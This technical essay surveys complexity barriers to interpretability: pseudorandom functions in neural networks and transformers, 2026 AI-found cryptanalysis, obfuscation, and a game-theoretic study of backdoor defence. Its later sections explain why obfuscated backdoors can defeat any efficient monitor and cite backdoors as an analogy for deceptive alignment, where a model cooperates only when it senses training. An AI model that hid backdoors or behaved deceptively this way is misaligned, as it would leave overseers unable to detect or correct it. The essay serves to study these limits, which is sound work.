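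A more careful construction reduces the depth to four. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* credits Naor and Reingold, together with Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks, with a candidate PRF family in threshold circuits of this depth. The circuits' width and the size of their weights are at most polynomial in the number of inputs. The bound on the weights matters because the way engineers initialise and regularise networks usually keeps the trained weights small.

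If this family is secure enough, no natural property works against threshold circuits of depth 4 or more. At depth 2, however, the test for nearly orthogonal rows works when the weights are small. For depth 3, researchers have found neither a natural-proofs barrier nor strong lower bounds.

The result carries over to ReLU networks at little cost. A threshold gate on bits with whole-number weights asks whether some whole number z is at least 0, and Krishnan and Mossel point out that

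ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

is 1 when it is and 0 when it is not. Replacing every gate this way at most doubles the depth, so eight ReLU layers are enough for the depth-4 family. This shows that suitable weights exist; whether training would ever find them is a separate question.

### Transformers, with and without written steps

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate feedforward layers like these with attention layers, which take weighted averages over positions in a text. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers if its arithmetic keeps only O(log n) bits per number on an input of n tokens. This is because each layer adds, multiplies and divides short numbers, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth.

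Their theorem is an upper limit on what transformers can compute, so it can't show that a transformer computes a PRF. It doesn't rule this out either, because this class contains the Naor-Reingold function. A transformer can compute a PRF if it is wide enough for one position to hold all n input bits. An attention layer can gather the bits there, and the feedforward layers can act as the depth-4 circuit.

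For a transformer of fixed depth to compute pseudorandom functions, its width has to grow with n. Ignoring position encodings, a transformer of fixed depth and width has a fixed number of weights. If each weight has O(log n) bits, there are only polynomially many possible settings, and a distinguisher could try them all. In practice this is a weak restriction, since current models have billions of weights and a typical key has 128 or 256 bits.

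A language model can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, which lets it do sequential work that may not fit in a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers allowed polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. For the 20-bit tree, a model could write down the 128-bit seed it reaches after each input bit, 20 seeds in all. With such steps, transformers can compute any PRF, including those built from an arbitrary one-way function, even if it isn't shallow.

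But the written steps may reveal the secret. Anyone who reads the seed the model wrote after the first input bit can compute the function on the half of inputs that start with that bit. The PRF guarantee holds only against an auditor who sees only the final answers.

### Inputs that are not bits

A PRF on bits is secure against an attacker who submits bits, but a neural network will also accept 0.5 or 2. Ciphers often combine an input bit x with a key bit k by exclusive or, and the obvious ReLU version is

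ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x),

which equals |x − k|. This is correct when x is 0 or 1. If an attacker submits x = 2, however, the result is 2 when k = 0 and 1 when k = 1, so it reveals the key bit.

Later layers of a cipher scramble such a leak but do not necessarily remove it. In *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2025), David Gerault, Anna Hambitzer, Eyal Ronen and Adi Shamir showed that inputs of this kind can be used to break natural ReLU implementations of block ciphers in linear time. They tested the attack on full AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key, and recovered all 1,000 random keys they tried. These networks still compute AES correctly on ordinary bits and are as secure there as AES itself, but neither is guaranteed for other inputs.

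Rounding each input to the nearest bit is not a complete fix. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so a rounding unit that outputs 0 for some inputs and 1 for others must also output every value in between, and an attacker can choose inputs that produce those intermediate values.

Gerault and colleagues nevertheless found a provably secure implementation, which adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the size of the input. A simple construction shows why a repair is possible:

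1. Round each input with a unit that returns exactly 0 below 1/3 and exactly 1 above 2/3.
2. Give each input an alarm that equals 1 between 1/3 and 2/3 and falls to 0 by 1/6 and 5/6.
3. Clip the cipher's output bit to between 0 and 1, subtract all the alarms, and apply a final ReLU.

If any input falls in the ambiguous range, the output is 0 regardless of the key. Otherwise the cipher receives exact bits, and the attacker can work out the alarms without help. A real-valued query therefore reveals no more than an ordinary one, and the original guarantee holds for every input. The guarantee still covers only black-box access, because someone who can set activations inside the network can bypass the first two steps.

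Krishnan and Mossel describe a real-valued function of n bits that a ReLU network with n + 1 layers and constant width computes exactly. Any network of depth d and width w that computes it exactly must have w^d at least proportional to 2^n. The proof of this bound needs no cryptographic assumption, and the natural proofs barrier doesn't apply to it, because the function's outputs have infinitely many digits and so don't form a Boolean truth table. But a shallow threshold circuit can compute the same outputs to any polynomial number of bits, so this exception to the barrier doesn't extend to networks that run on actual computers.

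### The assumptions in December 2026

For deep networks, and for models that write out their steps, the barrier only requires a sufficiently hard one-way function. For networks with few layers, it requires a PRF that is also shallow, such as the Naor-Reingold function, whose security depends on the hardness of one particular problem about powers modulo a prime. AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, which affect these two assumptions differently.

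*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. Breaking a system meant to withstand 2^128 steps would take about 2^64. Against a deliberately weakened version of HAWK, the attack recovered a key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

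The attack is a serious problem for HAWK. Green notes that doubling the key size could repair the scheme, but that would reduce its efficiency, which was its whole justification. The attack barely affects the barrier, which needs only subexponential hardness. If the best attack on a generator with a k-bit seed went from 2^k steps to 2^(k/2), the generator would still be more than hard enough.

Four months later, Anthropic released an opposite kind of result. Its models had found a quantum algorithm for some problems about structured lattices, the regular grids of points used in two of the new US encryption standards. The attack is useless in practice. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) cites an assessment by 21 cryptographers that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards.

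But the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, for example 2^((log k)^2), which for large k is below 2^(k^δ) for every δ above 0. A generator based on the affected problems would therefore not be hard enough for the theorem against an attacker with a quantum computer. Interpretability tools run on classical computers, and the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. Other results in the same release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Lattices matter here because Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen used them in 2012 to construct shallow PRFs, which are the main alternative to Naor and Reingold's.

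There were also unpublished results, which in November were a matter of speculation. On 25 November Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he was "virtually certain" that AI labs were holding back at least one major cryptographic result, but he was much less confident about what it was. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, gave as a reason for doubt that the labs' famous proofs had mostly confirmed what mathematicians already believed, whereas breaking a cipher takes a new idea.

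Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then confirmed part of the speculation in a joint statement on 5 December, disclosing that researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the algorithms or describe the attacks. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), Mozilla understood that there had been a substantial advance in classical attacks on at least one widely used public-key system. Mozilla had not seen the discovery, and people are still speculating about which system it affects.

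The uncertainty matters most for shallow networks. Widely used public-key systems rely on the difficulty of factoring or of computing discrete logarithms. If the undisclosed advance were a polynomial-time algorithm for discrete logarithms modulo p, it would break the Naor-Reingold function, the best-known candidate PRF in depth-4 circuits. A smaller speed-up, or an attack that works only on elliptic curves, might not break it.

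Deep networks can also compute ciphers such as AES and hash functions such as SHA-256. Cook expects these to be safer from mathematical breakthroughs because they contain less structure for an attacker to exploit, but this is a judgement about their design, and nobody has proved it.

### If there were no one-way functions

An attack on one scheme inverts one function or forges one kind of signature. To rule out one-way functions, someone would have to show that every efficiently computable function is easy to invert on typical inputs. None of the attacks disclosed in 2026 comes close to showing this.

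Breaking one specific function, devised by Leonid Levin, would be enough to rule out all one-way functions. Its input is a short program together with some data. The function runs the program on the data for a limited number of steps and returns the program and its output. If any one-way function exists, some fixed program computes one, and a random input contains that program with a probability that does not shrink as the data gets longer. An algorithm that inverted Levin's function on nearly all inputs would therefore invert that one-way function too.

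Without one-way functions, there would be no PRFs, and the main barrier theorem would rule out nothing. The unconditional barrier against constant-depth tests would remain. A universal structure detector still might not exist. Every efficiently samplable family of functions would have a distinguisher, but a single natural property has to reject all functions with small circuits, including those that nobody has an efficient way to find.

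Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can take the output of almost any efficient random process and find random choices that could have produced it. Training a network is such a process. In that case, an auditor who knew the training procedure and data could record the network's answers on many sample inputs, search for a training run that would give the same answers, and use the resulting network to predict the original's answers on similar inputs.

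"Efficient" would still mean only polynomial time, and the polynomial could be enormous. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that, for the same reason, a proof that P = NP would leave almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

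## What changes when the tool can read the weights

The natural proofs theorem covers tests whose only input is a truth table. Most interpretability researchers also have the network's weights, and a tool that reads them differs from such a test on each of the theorem's four main assumptions.

| Assumption | Test in the theorem | Tool that reads weights | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The truth table, 2^n bits long | The weights, which also let the tool compute any entry of the table | No. The weights already prove that a small circuit exists. |
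| Time allowed | Polynomial in 2^n | Polynomial in the number of weights | In a stricter form. The tool usually can't read the whole table. |
| Comparison class | Random functions | Other trained networks | No. A random function almost never has a network small enough to read. |
| Coverage | Every function with a small circuit | The networks an auditor expects to meet | Only if someone may have built the network to defeat the tool. |

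A network with 100 input bits and a million 16-bit weights has 16 million bits of weights, so a given architecture allows at most 2^16,000,000 such networks. There are 2^(2^100) Boolean functions on 100 bits, and 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30, so a random function has essentially no chance of matching any of these networks. An auditor who can read the weights knows that the function has a small circuit, because the network itself amounts to one. If strong pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient test on truth tables can reliably determine whether a function has a small circuit.

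In practice the auditor needs to answer other questions, such as whether a network always refuses a dangerous request or makes an exception for a particular phrase. Both kinds of network have small circuits, so the theorem doesn't apply to this comparison. Any barrier to telling them apart has to come from a different theorem, one about pairs of small networks.

An auditor's tool that reads the weights is allowed far less time than a truth-table test. At 100 input bits, a truth-table test may take 2^300 steps and still count as efficient. On a network with a million weights, a tool whose running time is the square of the number of weights takes 10^12 steps, enough to try only a tiny fraction of the inputs. If such a tool uses the weights only to run the network, a pseudorandom function (PRF) with ordinary polynomial-time security is enough to defeat it, without the subexponential hardness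 that Razborov and Rudich needed.

An auditor who checks only networks from ordinary training can use a tool that fails on PRFs, as long as training doesn't produce them. But if the supplier may have designed the network to pass inspection, the auditor needs a tool that works on every network the supplier could have built.

### A key in plain sight

AES-128 starts by combining each of its 128 input bits x with one key bit k by exclusive or. The obvious ReLU version, ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x), uses two neurons. Their biases, the constants that the neurons add to their weighted inputs, are −k and k. If the key begins 1011, the biases of the first eight neurons are

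(−1, 1), (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, 1).

An auditor who can read the weights and recognises the design can copy the whole key from 256 numbers. Without the weights, the auditor would have to search through 2^128 keys.

A reader who knows the key from the weights can predict every output. To test whether an unknown function is this one, the reader can compute one output bit for each of twenty inputs and compare those bits with the unknown function's. A random function would match all twenty less than one time in a million, so the test has an advantage of nearly 1. If AES is secure, this function still looks random to anyone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

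Simple changes to the weights do not hide the key. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. The biases for a key bit of 1 become −10 and 10, but those for a key bit of 0 remain zero. Shuffling the neurons does not hide the key either, because each neuron's incoming weights show which input bit it uses. But a designer could change the network much more thoroughly and still preserve its outputs.

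### How much a description adds

Complexity theorists have studied whether reading a circuit helps to answer questions about the function it computes. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) examines a conjecture, now called the Black-Box Hypothesis, that Boaz Barak and six co-authors proposed in their 2001 work on obfuscation. The conjecture concerns properties that depend only on the function, such as whether it ever outputs 1. A white-box algorithm receives a circuit for the function, while a black-box algorithm can only query the function and is told the number of input bits and an upper bound on the circuit's size. According to the hypothesis, if an efficient white-box algorithm can decide such a property, an efficient black-box algorithm can too.

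If the hypothesis were true, the weights would give an auditor at most a polynomial speed-up on yes-or-no questions about a network's behaviour. For example, a black-box algorithm needs about 2^n queries to find out whether a function with n input bits ever outputs 1, since it might do so on only one input. Under the hypothesis, no efficient white-box algorithm could answer this question either. Nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because this question is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is in NP.

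A disproof also looks difficult. Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that several natural kinds of counterexample would yield surprisingly fast ways to solve circuit satisfiability. For instance, if an efficient algorithm could read any circuit and decide whether its truth table contains an odd number of ones, then circuit satisfiability would have polynomial-size circuits.

They also found that reading a function's circuit can be much faster than querying the function only if the function has a fairly small circuit. If its smallest circuit is exponentially large, reading that circuit takes about as long as querying the function on every input. The functions that usable networks compute have fairly small circuits, so reading could still save a great deal of time on them.

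For some restricted kinds of program, we know whether reading the description helps. A read-once branching program is a flowchart that tests each input bit at most once along any path. Someone who can read the flowchart can quickly check whether it ever returns 1 by looking for a path from the start to a 1, while a black-box algorithm would need exponentially many queries. A monotone read-once formula uses only AND and OR and mentions each of its n input bits at most once. Reading the formula adds nothing essential, because about n^2 queries are enough to reconstruct it exactly.

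The reader's computing power matters too. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) considers readers that are constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, with size polynomial in the length of the description they read. It proves that such a reader can't decide any property of the functions that general circuits compute, unless the property holds for all functions or for none. The same is true of two-layer readers that also have majority gates.

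The proof starts with a function f that is too hard for the reader to compute. For any input y, it is easy to write down a circuit that computes f(y) and then uses the result to choose which of two fixed circuits to behave like. A reader that could tell which behaviour the circuit has could therefore compute f(y), which contradicts the choice of f. This argument barely applies to real interpretability tools. The reader in the proof fails because it can't carry out the computation the circuit describes, whereas a probe works on activations from a network that has already run.

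### Finding a simpler equivalent

One way to explain a network is to find a simpler one that computes the same function. Being able to read the weights doesn't make it easy to decide whether such a network exists. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that deciding whether a circuit has an equivalent below a given size is at least as hard as circuit satisfiability.

For example, an efficient test for whether a circuit has an equivalent with at most 10,000 gates could be used to find out whether a circuit C ever outputs 1. Someone with such a test can draw a random function h on 20 new input bits, build a circuit for C AND h, and test that. If C never outputs 1, the combined circuit always outputs 0, so it has a tiny equivalent. If C outputs 1 on some input, fixing that input turns the combined circuit, or any equivalent circuit, into a circuit for h. Almost no function of 20 bits has a circuit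 with only 10,000 gates, so the combined circuit almost certainly has no equivalent that small.

This is a worst-case result. If satisfiability is hard, no efficient method can decide the matter for every circuit, but the result doesn't show how often simplification succeeds on trained networks.

### Two definitions of obfuscation

The key in the AES example was readable because nobody had tried to hide it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function while its text reveals as little as possible about how it does so. If designers could obfuscate networks well enough, a barrier would apply even to tools that read weights.

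Barak and his co-authors defined an ideal form of obfuscation in 2001, which cryptographers call virtual black-box obfuscation. Let O(C) be the obfuscated version of a circuit C. For every efficient algorithm A that reads O(C) and returns one bit, there must be an efficient simulator S that only queries C and returns 1 with almost the same probability:

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| is negligible.

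Here S^C means that S can query C but can't read it. If every network could be obfuscated this way, an efficient tool could learn from an obfuscated network's weights only what it could learn from queries, and the black-box barrier would apply unchanged to tools that read the weights.

Barak and his co-authors proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Some functions reveal a secret when given a program that computes them. Anyone with an obfuscated version has such a program, but someone limited to queries does not. Under cryptographic assumptions, Barak and his co-authors also constructed PRFs that can't be obfuscated in this way, and they extended the main result to constant-depth threshold circuits. The proof shows that reading a program sometimes helps, but the functions it uses are contrived, and it doesn't show that the ideal is unattainable for a typical PRF. Assuming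 that one-way functions exist, they used the same functions to disprove a version of the Black-Box Hypothesis in which an algorithm only has to be right about a specified set of functions.

They proposed a weaker definition as well, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator meets it if, for any two circuits C1 and C2 that have the same size and compute the same function, every efficient distinguisher D has only a negligible advantage:

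|Pr[D(iO(C1)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C2)) = 1]| is negligible.

For example, two circuits for the majority of three bits are

(a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)) and (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c).

The left formula has four gates and the right one has five, so adding a gate that does nothing to the left one makes them the same size. After obfuscation, no efficient reader can tell which formula the obfuscator started with. The reader can still run the circuit and see that it computes majority.

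For interpretability, this separates claims about what a network computes from claims about how its designer wrote it. Suppose a tool reports whether the original circuit compared all three pairs of inputs. It must return "yes" with almost the same probability on both obfuscated circuits, so it can't be reliably right about both. This limit doesn't apply to claims about the function, such as that the output is 1 when a and b are both 1.

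iO also hides any secret that some equivalent circuit of the same size would hide. If C2 reveals no secret, then its obfuscated version doesn't either, and the obfuscated version of C1 is indistinguishable from it. But if every circuit for a function gives the secret away, iO can't protect it. The definition alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a PRF's key stays hidden.

### The assumptions behind iO and its cost

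For most of the two decades after 2001, nobody could base iO on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for long. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, then proved that iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if four problems are subexponentially hard. The four assumptions are:

- SXDH: the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which also protects the Naor-Reingold function, holds in both of two groups that a special kind of multiplication links together.
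- Learning with errors (LWE): systems of linear equations with a small error in every equation look random to anyone who doesn't know the solution.
- Learning parity with noise, in a version over large prime fields: the same is true when only a small share of the equations contain errors, but the errors can be of any size.
- A very simple pseudorandom generator exists: each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, and the output is longer than the seed by more than a constant factor.

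This proof assumes much more than the one-way function that the black-box barrier requires for deep networks. SXDH would fail if someone could efficiently compute discrete logarithms on the elliptic curves that supply its groups, which a large quantum computer could do. The unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December might also be relevant to SXDH. If SXDH failed, the proof would no longer support the existence of iO, although iO might still exist under other assumptions.

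The evidence that iO can resist an attacker with a quantum computer is weaker. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call whether such iO exists the main pressing question in the area. All the lattice-based candidates at the time relied on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers had already broken. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan investigated whether a method for obfuscating only PRFs, together with LWE, would be enough to obfuscate all programs.

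iO is not a barrier by itself. If every problem in NP were easy, an obfuscator could find the smallest circuit equivalent to its input and, among circuits of that size, output the first in alphabetical order. Any two equivalent circuits would produce the same output, so this would be perfect iO, but efficient auditors would also be able to solve every problem in NP. Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, proved that the absence of extra cost is peculiar to that situation. Unless randomised algorithms can solve NP problems efficiently, any efficient iO scheme must enlarge some circuits of s gates by at least about s/log s gates, up to a constant factor. For a million gates, s/log s is about 50,000.

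This bound applies to circuits with several output bits, and Lu and colleagues could not extend it to ordinary circuits with one output. A five percent increase would hardly deter anyone, but the known general schemes need far more computation. In a 2026 roadmap, PSE, an Ethereum research group, set a goal for the third quarter of the year of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits, which it described as the first practical iO beyond the scale of lookup tables. A language model's input can be thousands of tokens long, at about 17 bits per token, so current iO is far from being able to hide a working language model.

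### Backdoors as a game

Whether obfuscation could defeat an auditor in practice depends on what the auditor has to find. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this for backdoors, which make a model behave differently on particular inputs. They set up a game for a class of functions, such as all decision trees below a given size:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
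2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x* and on at most a share ε of all inputs, weighted by the distribution.
4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with x*. The defender has to decide which pair it is.

The defender sees a full description of the function and can draw random labelled examples from it. A defender who guesses wins half the time, and the class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

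The rules help the defender partly by letting it judge one particular input, as a monitor does while a model is running. Inspecting the model in advance, with no suspicious input to go on, would be harder. For that task, Christiano and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors, who showed that undetectable backdoors exist under cryptographic assumptions.

The defender's other advantage is that the trigger is random rather than chosen by the attacker. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no basis for deciding which was backdoored. A random trigger breaks this symmetry because the attacker needs a way to insert a backdoor for almost any trigger.

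### Classes that a defender can protect

If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. Perhaps surprisingly, a rarer backdoor is easier to catch, because a function that differs from a normal one on hardly any inputs has to be an unusual member of its class.

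The defender learns a new function from examples of the one it received and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. If the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender learns from about 200,000 examples, few enough that at least 80 percent of such samples contain no altered input. It repeats this many times with new examples and raises the alarm if most of the learned functions disagree with the received function on the suspicious input. With the constants in the paper's proof sketch, this method fails at most about 0.15 percent of the time.

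Large networks are much more flexible. The VC dimension of a ReLU network can be at least proportional to its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, the guarantee is useful only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The method's learning step also takes exponential time in general.

When an efficient learning algorithm exists, the defender can use it instead. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in it from random examples to any desired accuracy, whatever the distribution of inputs. Every such class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is below one over a suitable polynomial. Parity functions are one example, since an algorithm can learn them from noiseless examples by solving linear equations.

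The converse fails, at least in a model where all programs can consult a shared random function. In that model, Christiano and colleagues constructed a class of functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, but that a defender can protect by reading the function's description. Each function follows one of 2^n random-looking tables, except on one special input where its value can be set separately. The description lists this special input openly, so the defender only has to check whether an input matches it. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the shared random function if one-way functions exist.

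Decision trees are a more natural example of a defence that relies on reading. A decision tree tests one input bit at each step and returns the value at the leaf it reaches. If inputs are uniformly random, a defender can check how deep that leaf is and raise an alarm if it is too deep. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and an alarm for leaves deeper than 20 steps, a random input sets off the alarm with probability at most 1,000 × 2^-21, or less than one in 2,000, so false alarms are rare.

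If the trigger reaches a leaf of depth 20 or less in both the original and the backdoored tree, the two paths together test at most 40 bits. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on at least one in every 2^40 inputs (about 1.1 trillion). If the backdoor affects a smaller fraction of inputs, at least one of the two leaves must be deeper than 20. It is almost always the backdoored tree's leaf, because the original tree was fixed before the trigger was drawn at random, and the trigger is therefore unlikely to reach a deep leaf there.

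This defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and uses no examples, so it is much faster than learning the tree. Christiano and colleagues call such methods mechanistic because they make use of how a function computes its answer. Most interpretability research aims at something similar for neural networks.

Mechanistic defences can also fail on fairly simple functions. For example, a monitor that looks for gates receiving unusual inputs can miss a trigger in a formula. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simpler one only on a single trigger input, yet each of its gates receives every pattern of inputs with probability at least 1/8 when the formula's input is random. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is 1 on the trigger but on only one in 2^(n−1) random n-bit inputs, or one in 524,288 for 20 bits. A tool might therefore have to rewrite a network before it can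 detect a trigger from the activations.

### The class that no efficient defender can protect

By contrast, Christiano and colleagues proved that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) both exist. The attacker can succeed by changing the output on a single input out of 2^n. No polynomial-time defender can then win with probability noticeably above 1/2, even when given the whole circuit and the exact input whose output was changed.

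The defender's difficulty is entirely computational. There are at most about 2^41,000,000 circuits with 100 inputs and a million gates, so the class has a VC dimension of at most about 41 million. If one input in 2^100 triggers the backdoor, a defender with unlimited computing power would fail less than one time in 10^21. As in the search for a PRF's key, the information is present but no efficient algorithm can extract it.

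The theorem extends to neural networks of unrestricted depth, at least for inputs made of bits. Since anyone can efficiently convert a circuit into a ReLU network, a defender that worked on all such networks would also work on circuits.

The question is open for shallower networks. Christiano and colleagues ask whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. These circuits can compute everything that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can, so an efficient defence for them would also cover the fixed-depth networks that compute the Naor-Reingold function. Under the standard assumption that taking cube roots modulo a large composite number is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn logarithmic-depth circuits, so a defence would have to work without learning them.

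The result is most relevant when an auditor distrusts the network's supplier. A supplier with enough computing power to run indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) could deliver a network that no efficient monitor can protect, whatever interpretability methods the monitor uses. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) says that a theory of model internals is difficult partly because arbitrary models can be obfuscated in the worst case, and it studies typical random networks instead.

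Christiano and colleagues were mainly interested in a case without a malicious supplier. They use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are absent. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscated circuit their proof uses, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense.

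Nothing in training corresponds to the game's random trigger, so defences that depend on it may not transfer. Defences based on learning are especially doubtful, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. But a developer has the training data and can observe the whole training process, whereas the defender in the game sees only the finished function. In the proof's example, a defender who had the original PRF key could easily detect the trigger.

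## Why training examples cannot teach a secret pseudorandom function

In the backdoor proof, the attacker knows the key of a pseudorandom function (PRF) and builds it into the circuit. Most networks instead get their weights from training on examples. Such a network could learn someone's secret PRF only if training recovered the function from its inputs and outputs, which no efficient training method can do.

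### From a learner to a distinguisher

Suppose a learning algorithm studies a million random examples of a PRF with 100-bit inputs and then predicts the output bit at a new random input 51 percent of the time, whatever the key. Anyone could use it to attack the PRF:

1. Take an unknown function, which is either the PRF with a random key or a truly random function, and collect its outputs at a million random inputs.
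2. Run the learner on these examples.
3. Draw one more random input, ask the learner for a prediction, and look up the real output.
4. Accept if the two agree.

If the function is the PRF, this procedure accepts 51 percent of the time. If the function is random, its output at a new input is independent of everything the learner has seen, so the procedure accepts 50 percent of the time, ignoring a chance of less than one in 10^24 that the new input repeats an old one. Its advantage is therefore 0.01, far too large for a secure PRF. With 40,000 new inputs, the attacker would expect about 20,400 correct predictions for the PRF and 20,000 for a random function, with a standard deviation of about 100, and could tell the two apart about 98 percent of the time.

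Bogdanov and Rosen give the general version. If a learner of size t predicts a function of k bits with probability 1/2 + ε, the distinguisher's advantage is at least ε − t/2^k. Nothing in the argument depends on how the learner works. It could be gradient descent on a transformer, or a method that nobody has invented yet, and it may even choose its own inputs. (Gradient descent also has limits of its own, and can fail on functions that other efficient algorithms learn easily.)

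The obstacle is computation, as it was for the auditor who tried every key. There are about 340 billion possible 128-bit keys for every operation in a training run of 10^27 operations, and more examples do not narrow that gap.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved in *How to Construct Random Functions* that a family of efficiently computable functions fails some efficient randomness test exactly when some efficient algorithm does noticeably better than chance at the following task. The algorithm queries a function from the family, then picks a new input. It receives the function's output on that input and a random value, in random order, and must identify which is which.

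The algorithm takes the exam by running a test that makes P queries. It answers the test's first few queries truthfully, uses one of the two exam values for the next, and answers the rest at random. If it chooses the switching point at random and the test has advantage a, it passes with probability at least 1/2 + a/(2P). The three-query test for parity functions has an advantage of 1/2, which gives a pass rate of about 58 percent. Any regularity that an efficient black-box tool can detect in a keyed family would therefore help someone recognise outputs they had never seen.

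### Kearns and Valiant

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant credit Goldreich and his co-authors with the first hardness result for learners that may express their answer in any form. Earlier results applied only to learners restricted to a particular form, and that restriction can make an easy problem hard. For example, learning an OR of two ANDs is NP-hard if the learner must answer with another OR of two ANDs, but easy if it may use a different kind of formula.

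The earlier general result covered polynomial-size circuits, a very powerful class. In 1994 Kearns and Valiant extended it to Boolean formulae, finite automata and constant-depth threshold circuits, which they describe as a form of simplified neural network. An efficient learner for any of these, even one that predicts only slightly better than guessing, could break RSA encryption.

An eavesdropper on a public-key system is in the position of a learner. She can encrypt messages of her own with the public key and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. Each pair is a labelled example of the decryption function. That function has a small circuit, because the owner of the private key can compute it efficiently. A learner that worked on all small circuits would therefore let the eavesdropper decrypt anyone's messages.

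The examples in this proof follow a special distribution derived from the cipher. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, proved a similar result for three-layer ReLU networks with inputs from an ordinary Gaussian distribution. Their proof relies on the same very simple kind of pseudorandom generator (PRG) used to construct indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to every efficient algorithm, whereas most earlier results for shallow networks on natural inputs covered only gradient descent and related methods. Their result shows that some three-layer networks are hard to learn, but not how common such networks are.

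### Fortnow's theorem

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) therefore models trained networks as computable distributions, meaning that an efficient algorithm can calculate the probability of each next bit.

A PRG with a random seed also defines a distribution over strings that is easy to sample from but whose probabilities are hard to calculate. Anyone who could calculate them could distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings by accepting exactly the strings with probability above zero. For a generator that stretches 128 bits to 1,024, this test would accept every output and at most one random string in 2^896.

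The standard measure of how badly a model μ fits data from a distribution D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(D‖μ) = the average of log2(D(x)/μ(x)) over strings x drawn from D.

The KL divergence KL(D‖μ) is the average number of extra bits per string needed to encode data from D with a code designed for μ, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, the average of log2(1/μ(x)) over strings x from D, which equals this divergence plus the entropy of D. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount.

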